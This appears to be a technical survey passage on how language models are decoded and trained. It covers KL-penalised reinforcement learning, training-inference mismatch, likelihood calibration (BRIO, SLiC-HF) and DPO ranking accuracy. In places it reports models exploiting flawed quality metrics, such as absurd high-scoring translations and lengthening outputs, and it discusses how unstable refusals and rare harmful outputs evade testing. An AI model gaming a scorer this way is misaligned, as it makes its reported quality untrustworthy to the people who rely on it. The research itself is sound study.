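Further training would normally correct this, since it keeps raising the probability of the right answers. But a KL penalty can stop it before the order is right, as on the five-text tree, even when the average reward is high. Suppose the reference model spreads the same 0.6 over 1,000 wordings of the right answer, and β is 0.2. The exact solution multiplies the probability of each right answer by e⁵, or about 148, before rescaling. The expected reward rises to 0.996, but the wrong answer still has a probability of 0.45%, more than four times the 0.10% of any single right one. An exact search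 for the mode therefore returns the wrong answer, even though plain sampling from this model is almost always right.

Rare outputs have the opposite problem. If a model produces a harmful text once in 10,000 draws and earns the full reward of 1 otherwise, its expected reward is at least 0.9999 as long as the harmful text earns no less than 0. Over 10,000 draws, the chance of at least one such text is

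1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A larger penalty makes the expected reward more sensitive to the harmful text. With a reward of −1,000 for that text, the expected reward falls to about 0.90. But training can only penalise the outputs it samples, and a step with 512 samples would contain this text about 5% of the time.

Temperature changes such frequencies far more than it changes the average. Suppose the harmful text depends on one choice between two tokens, the harmful token has a probability of 0.0001, and temperature affects nothing else. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 cuts that probability to about 1 in 500,000, and lowering it to 0.5 cuts it to 1 in 100 million. If the harmful token is instead the more probable one, as in many repetition loops, lowering the temperature makes it more common.

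### Refusals that change between draws

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how much refusals vary. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A larger model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 settings. An index of how stable the decisions were at a given temperature fell from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1.

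A switch between partial and full compliance also counts as a changed label, so not every change means that a refusal gave way to a harmful answer. Some changes may come from the labelling, since a second judge agreed with the first on 89.1% of answers. The result at temperature 0 is also curious, because greedy decoding ignores the random seed and the index should therefore be 1 if the software is perfectly reproducible and the judge is perfectly consistent.

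Still, a single test can miss unstable behaviour. If a model complies with a certain request 5% of the time, one draw has a 95% chance of showing a refusal, while 20 draws have a 64% chance of including at least one compliant answer. For behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 draws, a tester needs about 30,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

REINFORCE and its successors assume that the sampled texts come from the model being trained, which is only roughly true in current systems. One program, such as vLLM, generates answers as fast as possible, and another computes the updates. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

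*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. The sampler, decoding greedily, began a sentence with "The problem states that". After "The problem states", the training program's most probable token was a colon followed by a line break, not "that". Most differences between the two programs' log-probabilities are tiny, but in a typical batch the largest were close to 1, which is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

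To test whether this matters, the researchers built VeXact, a slower sampler whose probabilities match the training program's bit for bit. They then ran REINFORCE once with vLLM and once with VeXact on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. With vLLM, the model's reward on AIME 2024 problems rose until step 280, then fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, it kept rising and reached 0.534.

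A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, showed the same pattern under GRPO. Its training reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, it fell to about 0.4 when the training program used the sampler's reported probabilities, and eventually to nearly zero when the program recalculated them. With recalculated probabilities, the usual estimates of how far the model had moved stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling.

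In another test on the same small model, the researchers checked whether updates moved each token's probability in the direction set by the reward. During the first ten steps, 17.3% of tokens moved the wrong way with vLLM and none did with VeXact. Because VeXact isolates rounding from every other cause, this comparison is the best evidence that the numerical differences alone can ruin training. It doesn't show that they always do, and many runs with ordinary samplers succeed.

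### Importance ratios

If the sampler gives a token probability q and the training program gives it p, the standard correction multiplies that token's update by the importance ratio p/q. For any update g, this restores the right average:

Σ q × (p/q) × g = Σ p × g, summed over all tokens the sampler can produce.

A token that the sampler draws half as often as it should counts double. This corrects the chance of drawing the token after a given beginning, but not the chance of reaching that beginning. Correcting for a whole answer would require multiplying the probability ratios of all its tokens, and 1,000 ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 21,000.

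Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show why even single ratios cause trouble. They measure the disagreement between the two programs by ε, the difference in the token's log-odds, and derive

p/q = p + (1 − p) × exp(ε).

If exp(ε) is 3, a token with p = 0.9 gets a ratio of 1.2, but one with p = 0.1 gets 2.8. In a mixture-of-experts model, rounding can send a token to different experts, which occasionally makes ε very large. In one trained model, exp(ε) averaged 7, but its square averaged 9.2 million. A few tokens can then dominate an update, so most systems limit the ratio, which introduces some bias.

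Yu and colleagues compared ten treatments on three mixture-of-experts models that they trained on grade-school mathematics problems. The table gives the main treatments' average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, as percentages over three runs.

| Treatment | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
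| Finer rounding (FP16) | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Exact ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Ratio capped at 2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Tokens with extreme ratios dropped (IcePop) | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Cap that tightens as p rises (CIS) | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

CIS, their own method, limits the ratio to 1 + 2.3 × (1 − p), which allows 3.07 at p = 0.1 but only 1.23 at p = 0.9. It came first on all three models, but on two of them it beat the next best method shown by only about half a point, which is within the variation between runs. On the largest model, the best correction scored 1.6 points higher than no correction. A badly placed cap hurt accuracy much more than no correction did. On Qwen1.5-MoE, a fixed cap of 1.13 affected about as many tokens as CIS but cut accuracy to 8.9%, because it mainly affected low-probability tokens.

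These accuracies come from greedy decoding. Correcting the sampler's probabilities makes the training updates more accurate for the sampled distribution, and any benefit for greedy answers is indirect.

### Low precision and old weights

Some systems deliberately widen the gap to save time, either by running the sampler with weights rounded to 8 bits or by letting it keep using old weights while training continues. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, tested both on Qwen3-0.6B with arithmetic puzzles. In the old-weights test, the sampler kept its initial weights for all 40 training steps.

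Besides importance ratios, they tested score centering, which subtracts the average of ∇ log p over tokens. This average is zero when the tokens come from the model's own distribution p, but equals −∇KL(q ‖ p) when they come from another distribution q. Without centering, the updates in the second case also pull the model towards the sampler wherever the expected reward is above average, and push it away wherever it is below. The table gives accuracy after training. The untrained model scored 8.2%.

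| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Sampler with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Capped importance ratio | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |
| Matching sampler, no correction needed | 46.5 | 46.5 |

Score centering alone fully repaired the damage from 8-bit rounding but did poorly when the sampler used old weights. Li and colleagues' explanation is that the rounding error stays about the same size throughout training, whereas the error from old weights grows with every update, and biased updates make it grow faster. On Qwen3-1.7B, importance ratios failed at step 11, when they had become so uneven that fewer than half of the samples effectively counted. Refreshing the sampler's weights at that point prevented later collapses.

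The experiment has only 64 test puzzles and uses an unusually old sampler, so the exact scores matter less than the reversal between the two columns. That reversal suggests a correction that works for one kind of mismatch may fail for another.

### Temperature and truncation in training

Li and colleagues ran every sampler at temperature 1 without truncation, so their results don't cover mismatches in temperature or truncation, but the same arithmetic applies. At temperature 0.5, a sampler changes token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.69 and 0.31. If the training program still uses the original probabilities, importance ratios of 0.87 and 1.3 correct the difference. The training program can instead apply temperature 0.5 as well, which makes both ratios 1.

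Both choices are consistent, but they train the model for different decoders. The first raises the expected reward of answers sampled at temperature 1, and the second raises it for answers sampled at temperature 0.5. Some samplers return probabilities computed before temperature or truncation is applied. Li and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution the token was sampled from.

Importance ratios can't fully correct for truncation, because a token that the sampler never draws has no update to reweight. In the earlier top-p example, truncation removes a token with probability 0.05 and rescales the others from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15 to 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. If the training program still computes probabilities over all four tokens, the ratio is 0.95 for each of the three that remain. These ratios multiply across an answer, so if truncation removes 1% of the probability at each of 1,000 steps,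 the ratio for the whole answer is about 0.00004.

The Chinese company DeepSeek solved this by reusing the sampler's choices. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its sampler records which tokens survive truncation at each step, and the training program uses that record as a mask, removing all other tokens before it computes probabilities. In the example, both programs then use 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16, and the ratio is 1 until the weights change. DeepSeek uses truncation to keep extremely improbable tokens out of the training answers. It reports that top-p sampling with this mask kept the model's language consistent during reinforcement learning, but gives no figures for the effect.

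DeepSeek applies the same idea to mixture-of-experts models by recording which experts the sampler used and using the same ones in training. It calls this crucial for stable training and has done it since an update of DeepSeek-V3 in March 2025. It also skips answers with below-average rewards if their probability has changed too much since sampling, and says this stabilised some runs.

The mask removes tokens in the tail of the distribution from the probabilities that training adjusts, so the reward doesn't directly affect their logits, although changes elsewhere in the network can still move them. If developers later serve the model with plain sampling, users can receive tokens that its reinforcement learning never tested.

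## Calibrating probabilities so that better texts score higher

Raising a model's expected reward can still leave it assigning higher probability to worse texts. In the example from Shen and colleagues, the model with the higher expected reward gave its highest probability to the second-best translation. Calibration methods train the ranking directly by comparing several candidate outputs for the same prompt and adjusting the outputs' log-likelihoods until the better ones score higher.

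### Two meanings of calibration

In the sense used here, a model is calibrated if it gives higher log-likelihoods to better texts. In the older and more common sense, a calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the tokens to which it gives a probability of 0.8 should be correct.

A model can be calibrated without ranking better texts higher, or the reverse. In the contaminated-data example of Yoshida and colleagues, the model reproduces the frequencies in the data exactly, so it is calibrated, but it still ranks the empty text above every good translation. Conversely, raising all whole-text probabilities to the same positive power changes the model's confidence but not the order of the texts.

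Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, measured both properties in BART when it summarised news articles. BART's average confidence in its tokens was 74%, but only 37% of them counted as correct when compared with a human summary. To test the order, they took the best and the worst of several candidate summaries for each article, as judged by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the human summary. The best averaged 54.0 out of 100 and the worst 33.5, a large gap, but BART gave the better summary the higher probability only 54.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

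Ordinary training does little to make a model assign higher probabilities to better summaries. Its loss depends only on the probability of the human summary, so training never compares other summaries with each other.

### Ranking candidates step by step

BRIO and a similar method from Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, use the same procedure:

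1. The model first trains on human texts with the usual likelihood loss.
2. It writes several candidates for each training input, using beam search or sampling.
3. A quality measure scores each candidate by its similarity to the human text.
4. Training continues with a loss that penalises candidates whose log-likelihoods are in the wrong order.
5. A second term in the loss keeps the model close to where it started.

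For a better candidate y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, the ranking loss that worked best for Zhao and colleagues is

max(0, β − log p(y⁺ | x) + log p(y⁻ | x)).

This is called a hinge loss, and β is the lead in log-likelihood that the better text has to reach. Suppose β is 1, the better text has a log-likelihood of −14, and the worse one has −12. The worse text is e², or about 7.4, times as probable, and the loss is 1 + 14 − 12 = 3. Training raises the better text's log-likelihood and lowers the worse one's. Once they reach −12.5 and −13.5, the better text is about 2.7 times as probable, the loss is zero, and the pair has no further effect on training.

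The loss would also be zero at −30 and −31, when both texts have become extremely improbable. This is one reason for the second term, which can be the usual likelihood loss on the human text or a KL divergence from the starting model. Zhao and colleagues found that the two worked about equally well, and that 85% of the improvement remained without either.

BRIO compares all the candidates at once. It divides each log-likelihood by a power of the text's length, f(y) = log p(y | x) / |y|ᵃ, and sorts the candidates from best to worst. The ranking loss is

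Σ max(0, f(yⱼ) − f(yᵢ) + (j − i) × λ), summed over all pairs with i < j.

The required lead grows with the distance in rank, so the best candidate has to beat the second by λ and the fourth by 3λ. Liu and colleagues combined the ranking loss with the usual likelihood loss and got the best results when the ranking loss had 100 times the weight. With the ranking loss alone, the model could still choose among finished summaries but could no longer write them. Liu and colleagues explain that writing requires good predictions of each token, whereas the ranking loss only constrains whole texts.

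The exact loss formula seems to matter less than comparing candidates. In tests by Zhao and colleagues on four summarisation datasets, the pairwise hinge loss improved the average ROUGE score by 4.3%, while BRIO's loss and a loss that raises the average quality of the candidates each improved it by about 3.5%.

### Does more search still make the output worse?

A model that ranks its texts well should benefit from a wider beam. Liu and colleagues tested this on CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with short summaries. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure the overlap in single words between generated and reference summaries.

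| Beam width | BART | BRIO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44.3 | 47.8 |
| 10 | 43.8 | 48.0 |
| 20 | 43.5 | 48.1 |
| 50 | 43.1 | 48.2 |
| 100 | 42.8 | 48.2 |

BART's summaries got steadily worse as the beam widened, while BRIO's got slightly better. Zhao and colleagues found the same contrast on four datasets with up to 20 candidates, whether the candidates came from beam search or sampling. Their calibrated models also hardly needed length normalisation. Removing it from beam search lowered ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail by 5.4 points for the ordinary model but only 0.05 for the calibrated one.

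The gains extended beyond news. Zhao and colleagues calibrated a 2-billion-parameter model on eight datasets covering summarising, answering questions, writing questions and turning structured data into sentences. Scores rose on all eight, by 0.2 to 3.7 ROUGE points. The calibrated models used a beam of 10 and the uncalibrated ones a beam of 5, but a wider beam would probably not have helped the uncalibrated models much.

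These results don't show that calibration makes a model's most probable output a good one, because neither group ran an exact search to find that output. If the candidates for calibration come from a beam search that never returns an empty text, as in the translation tests by Stahlberg and Byrne, the ranking loss never compares the empty text with anything, so the empty text may well remain the most probable output.

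The calibrated order is also far from accurate. BRIO put the best candidate above the worst 79.6% of the time, up from 54.8%, but these pairs are the easiest to order. Across 16 of each model's own candidates, the rank correlation between probability and ROUGE rose only from 0.05 to 0.18, where 1 is a perfect match.

Ranking removed one fault that came from the data. Some human summaries in CNN/DailyMail contain the phrase "click here", left over from a web page. BART reproduced the phrase in 96 of its test summaries, and BRIO in none. Liu and colleagues suggest that candidates with the phrase rarely scored well, so training made them less probable.

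### Why the model should write its own candidates

A ranking loss corrects the order of the texts it is applied to, but many ranking errors never affect the output, as in the five-text tree. Candidates from the model's own decoder are more useful because they show which wrong texts the decoder is likely to return.

In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters when human preferences replace similarity to a reference text. They had 64,000 human comparisons between summaries that other models had written of Reddit posts. One version of the method trained directly on these pairs. The other drew eight summaries from the model being trained and ranked them with a network trained on the human comparisons.

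Training converged reliably on the model's own summaries, but on the other models' summaries the outputs kept getting longer and training never settled, even though the ranking loss fell as expected. The final scores differed less than this suggests. The ranking network placed the model's summary above the human one in 86% of cases after the model trained on its own summaries, and in 83% after it trained on the others. For the 83% result, the researchers used the same ranking network to pick a checkpoint from before the outputs grew too long. When a separate reward model ordered the model's own summaries, the figure was 82%. Training on other models' texts can therefore work, but it needs closer monitoring.

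Human judges also preferred the human-feedback version. Comparing four summaries for each of 100 posts, they chose the calibrated model's summary 73% of the time, the human-written one 13%, and those from two models trained only with the likelihood loss 5% each. One of those two models was trained on the best of eight sampled summaries, so training on good examples doesn't fully explain the calibrated model's advantage. The calibrated model also beat a model about eight times its size, trained with reinforcement learning, in 66% of comparisons. However, its summaries were slightly longer, and the two models did about equally well at similar lengths.

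### Moving a costly decoder's choice into the model

Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which returns the sample that agrees best with the others, is too slow for most uses. Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023), in *MBR and QE Finetuning*, ran it once to create training data. Their translation model drew 256 samples for each sentence, and the decoder made about 65,000 comparisons to choose one. They then trained the model on the chosen translations with the ordinary likelihood loss, and it translated new sentences using beam search with a width of 4.

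They also tried quality estimation, a way to choose among samples that takes less computation. A network predicts human ratings from the source sentence and the translation, without a human translation to compare against, so 256 samples need only 256 scores. The table gives English-German results on Comet20, another network trained to predict human ratings. In every row, the original model received the additional training and then used beam search.

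| Additional training texts | Comet20 |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8 |
| Its own beam search outputs | 57.1 |
| Its own samples, chosen by minimum Bayes risk | 58.0 |
| Its own samples, chosen by quality estimation | 59.6 |
| Human translations of the same sentences | 61.0 |
| Its own samples for 200,000 web sentences, chosen by minimum Bayes risk | 59.9 |
| The same, chosen by quality estimation | 60.5 |
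| Samples from the larger PaLM-2 for these web sentences, chosen by minimum Bayes risk | 63.5 |

The model got slightly worse when it trained on its own beam search outputs, so the benefit comes from the selection, not from extra training on its own text. With enough sentences, beam search even scored higher than the compute-heavy decoder it was imitating, minimum Bayes risk decoding with the original model, which scored 59.4.

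This method doesn't compare good texts with bad ones, so any improvement in their ranking is indirect. The trained models still depended on a decoder that searches for probable text. The best model in the study scored 63.6 with beam search and 62.7 with greedy decoding, but only 58.9 with sampling, even though the sampler excluded very improbable tokens.

### Likelihood as an estimate of quality

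A ranking loss ignores how much better one text is than another. Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, instead train for the Pearson correlation between log-likelihood and estimated quality, which is 1 when the two lie exactly on a rising line. For k candidates with log-likelihoods z and quality scores q, the loss is

−(1/k) × Σ [(zᵢ − mean of z) / (standard deviation of z)] × [(qᵢ − mean of q) / (standard deviation of q)].

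Suppose three translations have quality scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and log-likelihoods of −10, −11 and −12. The hinge loss with β = 1 is zero for every pair. The correlation between quality and log-likelihood is only 0.93, because the third translation is much worse than the second, but the gap in log-likelihood between them is the same as between the first and second. If the log-likelihoods were −10, −10.5 and −13, the correlation would be 1. The correlation doesn't depend on the absolute level of the log-likelihoods, so Wu and colleagues add the usual likelihood loss on the best candidate.

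Wu and colleagues applied the method to Tower, a family of translation models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using about 2,000 English sentences per target language. In the main experiments, the 16 candidates for each sentence came from GPT-4o-mini, not from the model being trained. These results support the view that outside candidates can work, and the paper also reports substantial gains with the model's own candidates.

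Before calibration, beam search of width 5 did worse than drawing ten samples and selecting one with a quality estimator. After calibration, it did about as well as selecting from 100 samples in the same way. These comparisons used one metric to select among the samples and another to judge the results.

Calibration also made the model's likelihood useful for detecting bad translations. On about 1,000 English-German segments rated by expert translators, the rank correlation between a Tower model's average log-likelihood per token and the ratings was about 0.52. Fine-tuning on the best of 16 candidates raised it to about 0.54. Calibration raised it further, and the 13-billion-parameter model's likelihood then correlated better with the ratings than the scores from CometKiwi, a widely used quality estimator. These correlations mostly compare translations of different sentences, so they are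 weaker evidence of whether the model can rank several translations of the same sentence.

### When the quality measure is wrong

With all these methods, a model can learn the mistakes of whatever scores its texts. The ranking network in the human-feedback study matched human judgments on 73% of pairs, so roughly a quarter of the training labels may have been wrong. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many pairs, but a consistent preference in the scorer does not. After training, the model's summaries averaged about 38 words, up from 24, while the human summaries averaged 27.

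The strongest evidence of harm comes from decoding. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) sampled 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro and used various neural metrics to choose one. When they used a single metric, professional-style error annotation in six language pairs showed no general improvement over greedy decoding. In four cases the chosen translations were significantly worse, even though they scored significantly better on other neural metrics.

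In one example, a Chinese customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. Two metrics gave a higher score to a fluent but wrong translation, in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that choosing translations by a single metric used to help mainly by making them more fluent. Recent models are already fluent, so the loss of accuracy may now outweigh the benefit.

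Testing with a different metric does not rule this out, because many metrics are trained on the same human ratings and share the same biases. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, used the metric COMET to choose among 20 English-Chinese translations. The COMET score rose by 1.2 points, but chrF, which measures overlap in short strings of characters, fell by 3.5.

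Training with a metric probably does less damage than decoding with it. A decoder that picks the top score from 128 samples can exploit an error the metric makes on a single sentence, whereas a model mainly learns patterns that recur across many examples. Pombal and colleagues found weaker distortions when a metric only selected the training data. A model trained on texts chosen by CometKiwi improved on all nine metrics they used, including simple word overlap. But they also cite earlier work in which models optimised for the metric BLEURT produced absurd translations with high scores.

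Wu and colleagues calibrated the same Tower model with three different quality measures and tested each result on all three:

| Gain measured on | Trained with COMET | Trained with XCOMET | Trained with CometKiwi-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | +0.8 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| XCOMET | +1.4 | +2.8 | +2.7 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | +2.1 | +2.4 | +3.5 |

Training with COMET gave the smallest gain on COMET, though it should have given the largest if the model had only learned to exploit the measure used in training. The three measures are closely related, however, so human ratings are better evidence. Bilingual raters who didn't know which system produced each translation preferred the calibrated model's Chinese output in 106 of 200 cases and the original's in 32. For Russian, the figures were 93 and 44. In a study by Finkelstein and colleagues, nine professional translators also found fewer errors after a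 model already trained on human translations was trained further on its own samples, chosen by quality estimation. The average penalty fell from 1.18 to 1.10.

The human ratings make it unlikely that the gains in these translation studies are only an artefact of the metrics, but they don't show that accuracy improved as much as style. Wu and colleagues report that most of the improvement for Chinese came from translations with errors in grammar, wording or tone, which is where Kovacs and colleagues would expect a metric to help. The benefit could therefore shrink for models that already write well.

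One remedy is to use several metrics at once. Kovacs and colleagues chose the translation with the best average rank across a varied set of metrics, and human raters found these translations significantly better than those from greedy decoding. They tested this only for decoding, but the same average rank could order the candidates for a ranking loss.

*BRIDO* (2025) aims to reduce invented facts in summaries. It keeps BRIO's ranking loss but ranks candidates by their similarity to one another instead of to the human summary. An invented fact that appears in only one candidate then counts against that candidate. But if most candidates share the same invented fact, this ranking would reward it. Kovacs and colleagues raise the same concern about minimum Bayes risk decoding.

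The definition of quality can also change after training. A calibrated model would then need retraining, whereas a decoder that uses a separate quality model would need only a new quality model. Josifoski and colleagues recommend using a separate quality model when the model's use no longer matches its training. Their preferred method, value-guided beam search, adds an estimate of the finished text's quality to the log-likelihood at every step. When use and training still match, they advise keeping ordinary beam search.

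## Preference tuning that measures progress against a reference model

Calibration losses such as BRIO's compare the log-likelihoods that a model gives to different texts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares how far those log-likelihoods have moved since training began. Each training pair has a chosen answer, which raters preferred, and a rejected one. The decoder uses only the trained model's probabilities, so a model can improve on a pair by DPO's measure and still give the rejected answer the higher probability.

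### From a reward to a loss on pairs

The derivation, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets out step by step, starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised reward objective, p_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log(π\*(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)) + β × log Z(x).

The reward can therefore be read off from the probabilities of the trained model and the reference model. The next step links rewards to raters' choices. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which only the difference between two rewards matters:

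P(a rater prefers y⁺ to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The term log Z(x) would be very hard to compute, because it covers every possible text, but it is the same for both answers and cancels. Let M be the margin, the log-likelihood of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and let M_ref be the same quantity under the reference model. The loss for a pair is then

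DPO loss = −log σ(β × (M − M_ref)).

Training on this loss doesn't require sampling from the model. When training starts, M equals M_ref, so the loss is log 2, or 0.693, for every pair, whether or not the reference model ranks the two answers correctly.

### A lower loss with the wrong answer still ahead

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model favours the rejected answer. The table's middle row shows the pair after some training, and the last row shows where the two answers become equally probable.

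| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −50 | −47 | −3 | 0.693 |
| After some training | −49 | −48 | −1 | 0.598 |
| Equal probabilities | −48.5 | −48.5 | 0 | 0.554 |

The margin has improved by 2, which lowers the loss to −log σ(0.2) = 0.598. The rejected answer used to be 20 times as probable as the chosen one and is now 2.7 times as probable, so the order is still wrong. The chosen answer becomes more probable only when the loss falls below 0.554.

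Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove the general rule. If the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-likelihood that is higher by c, the trained model ranks the pair correctly exactly when its loss on that pair is at most

−log σ(β × c).

The proof is short. The order is right when M is at least 0 (they count a tie as right). Since M_ref is −c, this means that the margin has improved by at least c, and the loss falls steadily as the improvement grows. With β = 0.1, the thresholds are:

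| Lead of the rejected answer in the reference model (c) | Loss needed for the right order |
|---|---|
| −3 (the chosen answer leads) | 0.854 |
| 0 | 0.693 |
| 3 | 0.554 |
| 10 | 0.313 |
| 30 | 0.049 |
| 50 | 0.007 |

A lead of 30 may sound extreme, but between two answers of 300 tokens it takes an average difference of only 0.1 per token.

The loss alone therefore doesn't show whether the model ranks a pair correctly. At a loss of 0.6, the order is right if the reference model was neutral, but wrong if it favoured the rejected answer by 3. The average loss over many pairs is even less informative. Suppose the reference model favours the chosen answer by 3 in one pair and the rejected answer by 3 in another. If training raises the first margin from 3 to 13 and leaves the second unchanged, the average loss falls from 0.693 to 0.503, but ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model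 gives the chosen answer the higher probability, stays at 50%.

### Where perfect training would stop

More training doesn't always correct the order, because raters disagree. If a share α of them prefer the chosen answer, the average loss over their votes is lowest when σ(β × (M − M_ref)) equals α. Chen and colleagues write the result as a formula for the odds between the two answers:

π\*(y⁺ | x) / π\*(y⁻ | x) = [p_ref(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x)] × (α / (1 − α))^(1/β).

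In the example above, σ(0.2) is 0.55. If 55% of raters preferred the chosen answer, training would already be complete, even though the rejected answer would still be 2.7 times as probable as the chosen one.

A large majority may not be enough either. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected answer 9 times the probability of the chosen one, while 73% of raters prefer the chosen one. The raters' odds are 0.73/0.27, or 2.7. With β = 0.5, the formula squares this to 7.3 and divides it by 9, giving odds of 0.81, so the exact optimum still ranks the rejected answer first. With β = 0.4, the raters' odds become 12.0 and the result is 1.34, so the chosen answer ranks first. The order switches at a β of about 0.45.

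A majority of size α can overturn a lead of up to log(α / (1 − α)) / β. At β = 0.1, a 73% majority can overturn a lead of up to 9.9, which means the reference model gives the rejected answer about 21,000 times the probability of the preferred one. A 55% majority can overturn a lead of only 2, or a factor of 7.4. This limit follows from the KL-penalised objective, which balances the raters' preferences against divergence from the reference model.

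Most datasets record one rater's choice or only the majority's. The loss then treats every preference as unanimous and has no finite optimum, because it keeps falling as the margin grows. A pair's final order then depends on when training stops.

### Ranking accuracy in 2024

Chen and colleagues used the formula to calculate an idealised ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that a perfectly trained model would put in the right order. They compared it with the measured accuracy of four open models on AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset. Zephyr and Tulu 2 were trained with DPO. The table gives percentages, and the idealised values are medians over a range of β.

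| Model | Log-likelihood per token: measured | Idealised | Whole-text log-likelihood: measured | Idealised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 54 | 98 | 42 | 99 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 53 | 97 | 42 | 99 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 54 | 73 | 40 | 93 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53 | 97 | 40 | 99 |

With length normalisation, the models did little better than chance. Without it, they did worse than chance, at least partly because raters tend to choose longer answers, which have lower whole-text probabilities.

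The gap between measured and idealised accuracy, which runs from 19 to 59 points, overstates how badly training failed. The idealised values assume the model was trained on the same pairs used to measure accuracy, with the true share of raters behind each choice. Zephyr's preference training used a different dataset, UltraFeedback, so part of its gap reflects imperfect transfer between datasets.

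Chen and colleagues' own training runs are better evidence. They trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B with DPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, using three random seeds each, and tracked how the models ranked 1,000 of the training pairs. When its validation loss was lowest, Pythia had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mostly because margins had grown on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. These were training pairs, so poor generalisation can't explain the result.

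The hardest pairs to correct were also much longer than the easy ones. This fits the threshold rule, since small differences per token add up to a larger lead in a longer text. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which introduces a method that drops the reference model, likewise reports that after DPO only about half of the training pairs were in the right order by average log-likelihood.

### Ignoring the reference model where it is wrong

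In February 2026, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, traced the problem to the strength of DPO's updates. Each update raises the margin with a strength proportional to

σ(−β × (M − M_ref)).

The update strength is 0.5 at the start of training and shrinks as the model's margin rises above the reference model's. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, β is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the current margin is −1. The strength has already dropped to 0.12, although the rejected answer is still ahead. Without the reference term, it would be 0.73, about six times as much. They call this early drop "premature satisfaction".

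The paper's example uses a larger β than its experiments, which set β to 0.01 or 0.1 for standard losses. At β = 0.1, the strength for the same pair falls only from 0.5 to 0.45. It falls to 0.12 once the margin has improved by 20, for instance from −30 to −10. Early fading is therefore mainly a problem for pairs that the reference model gets badly wrong, which are more likely when answers are long.

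Their remedy, HyPO (short for Hybrid-DPO), changes one term of the loss:

HyPO loss = −log σ(β × (M − max(M_ref, 0))).

HyPO is the same as ordinary DPO when the reference model favours the chosen answer, but treats the reference model as neutral when it favours the rejected one. For the pair with a reference margin of −3 and β = 0.1, the loss now starts at 0.854 and falls to 0.744 when the trained model's margin reaches −1. It reaches 0.693 when the two answers are equally probable, so for such pairs a loss below 0.693 means that the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

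The change would still be necessary with a better reference model. Yuan and colleagues tried three versions of Llama-3-8B as the reference on UltraFeedback. Even the strongest, which had already been through preference training, ranked the rejected answer above the preferred one in about 45% of pairs.

With identical settings, HyPO ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for DPO. A judge preferred HyPO's answers to DPO's 55.9% of the time. The table shows the main results as percentage win rates against answers from versions of GPT-4. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

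| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | AlpacaEval 2: HyPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 22.6 | 32.8 | 7.9 | 13.9 |
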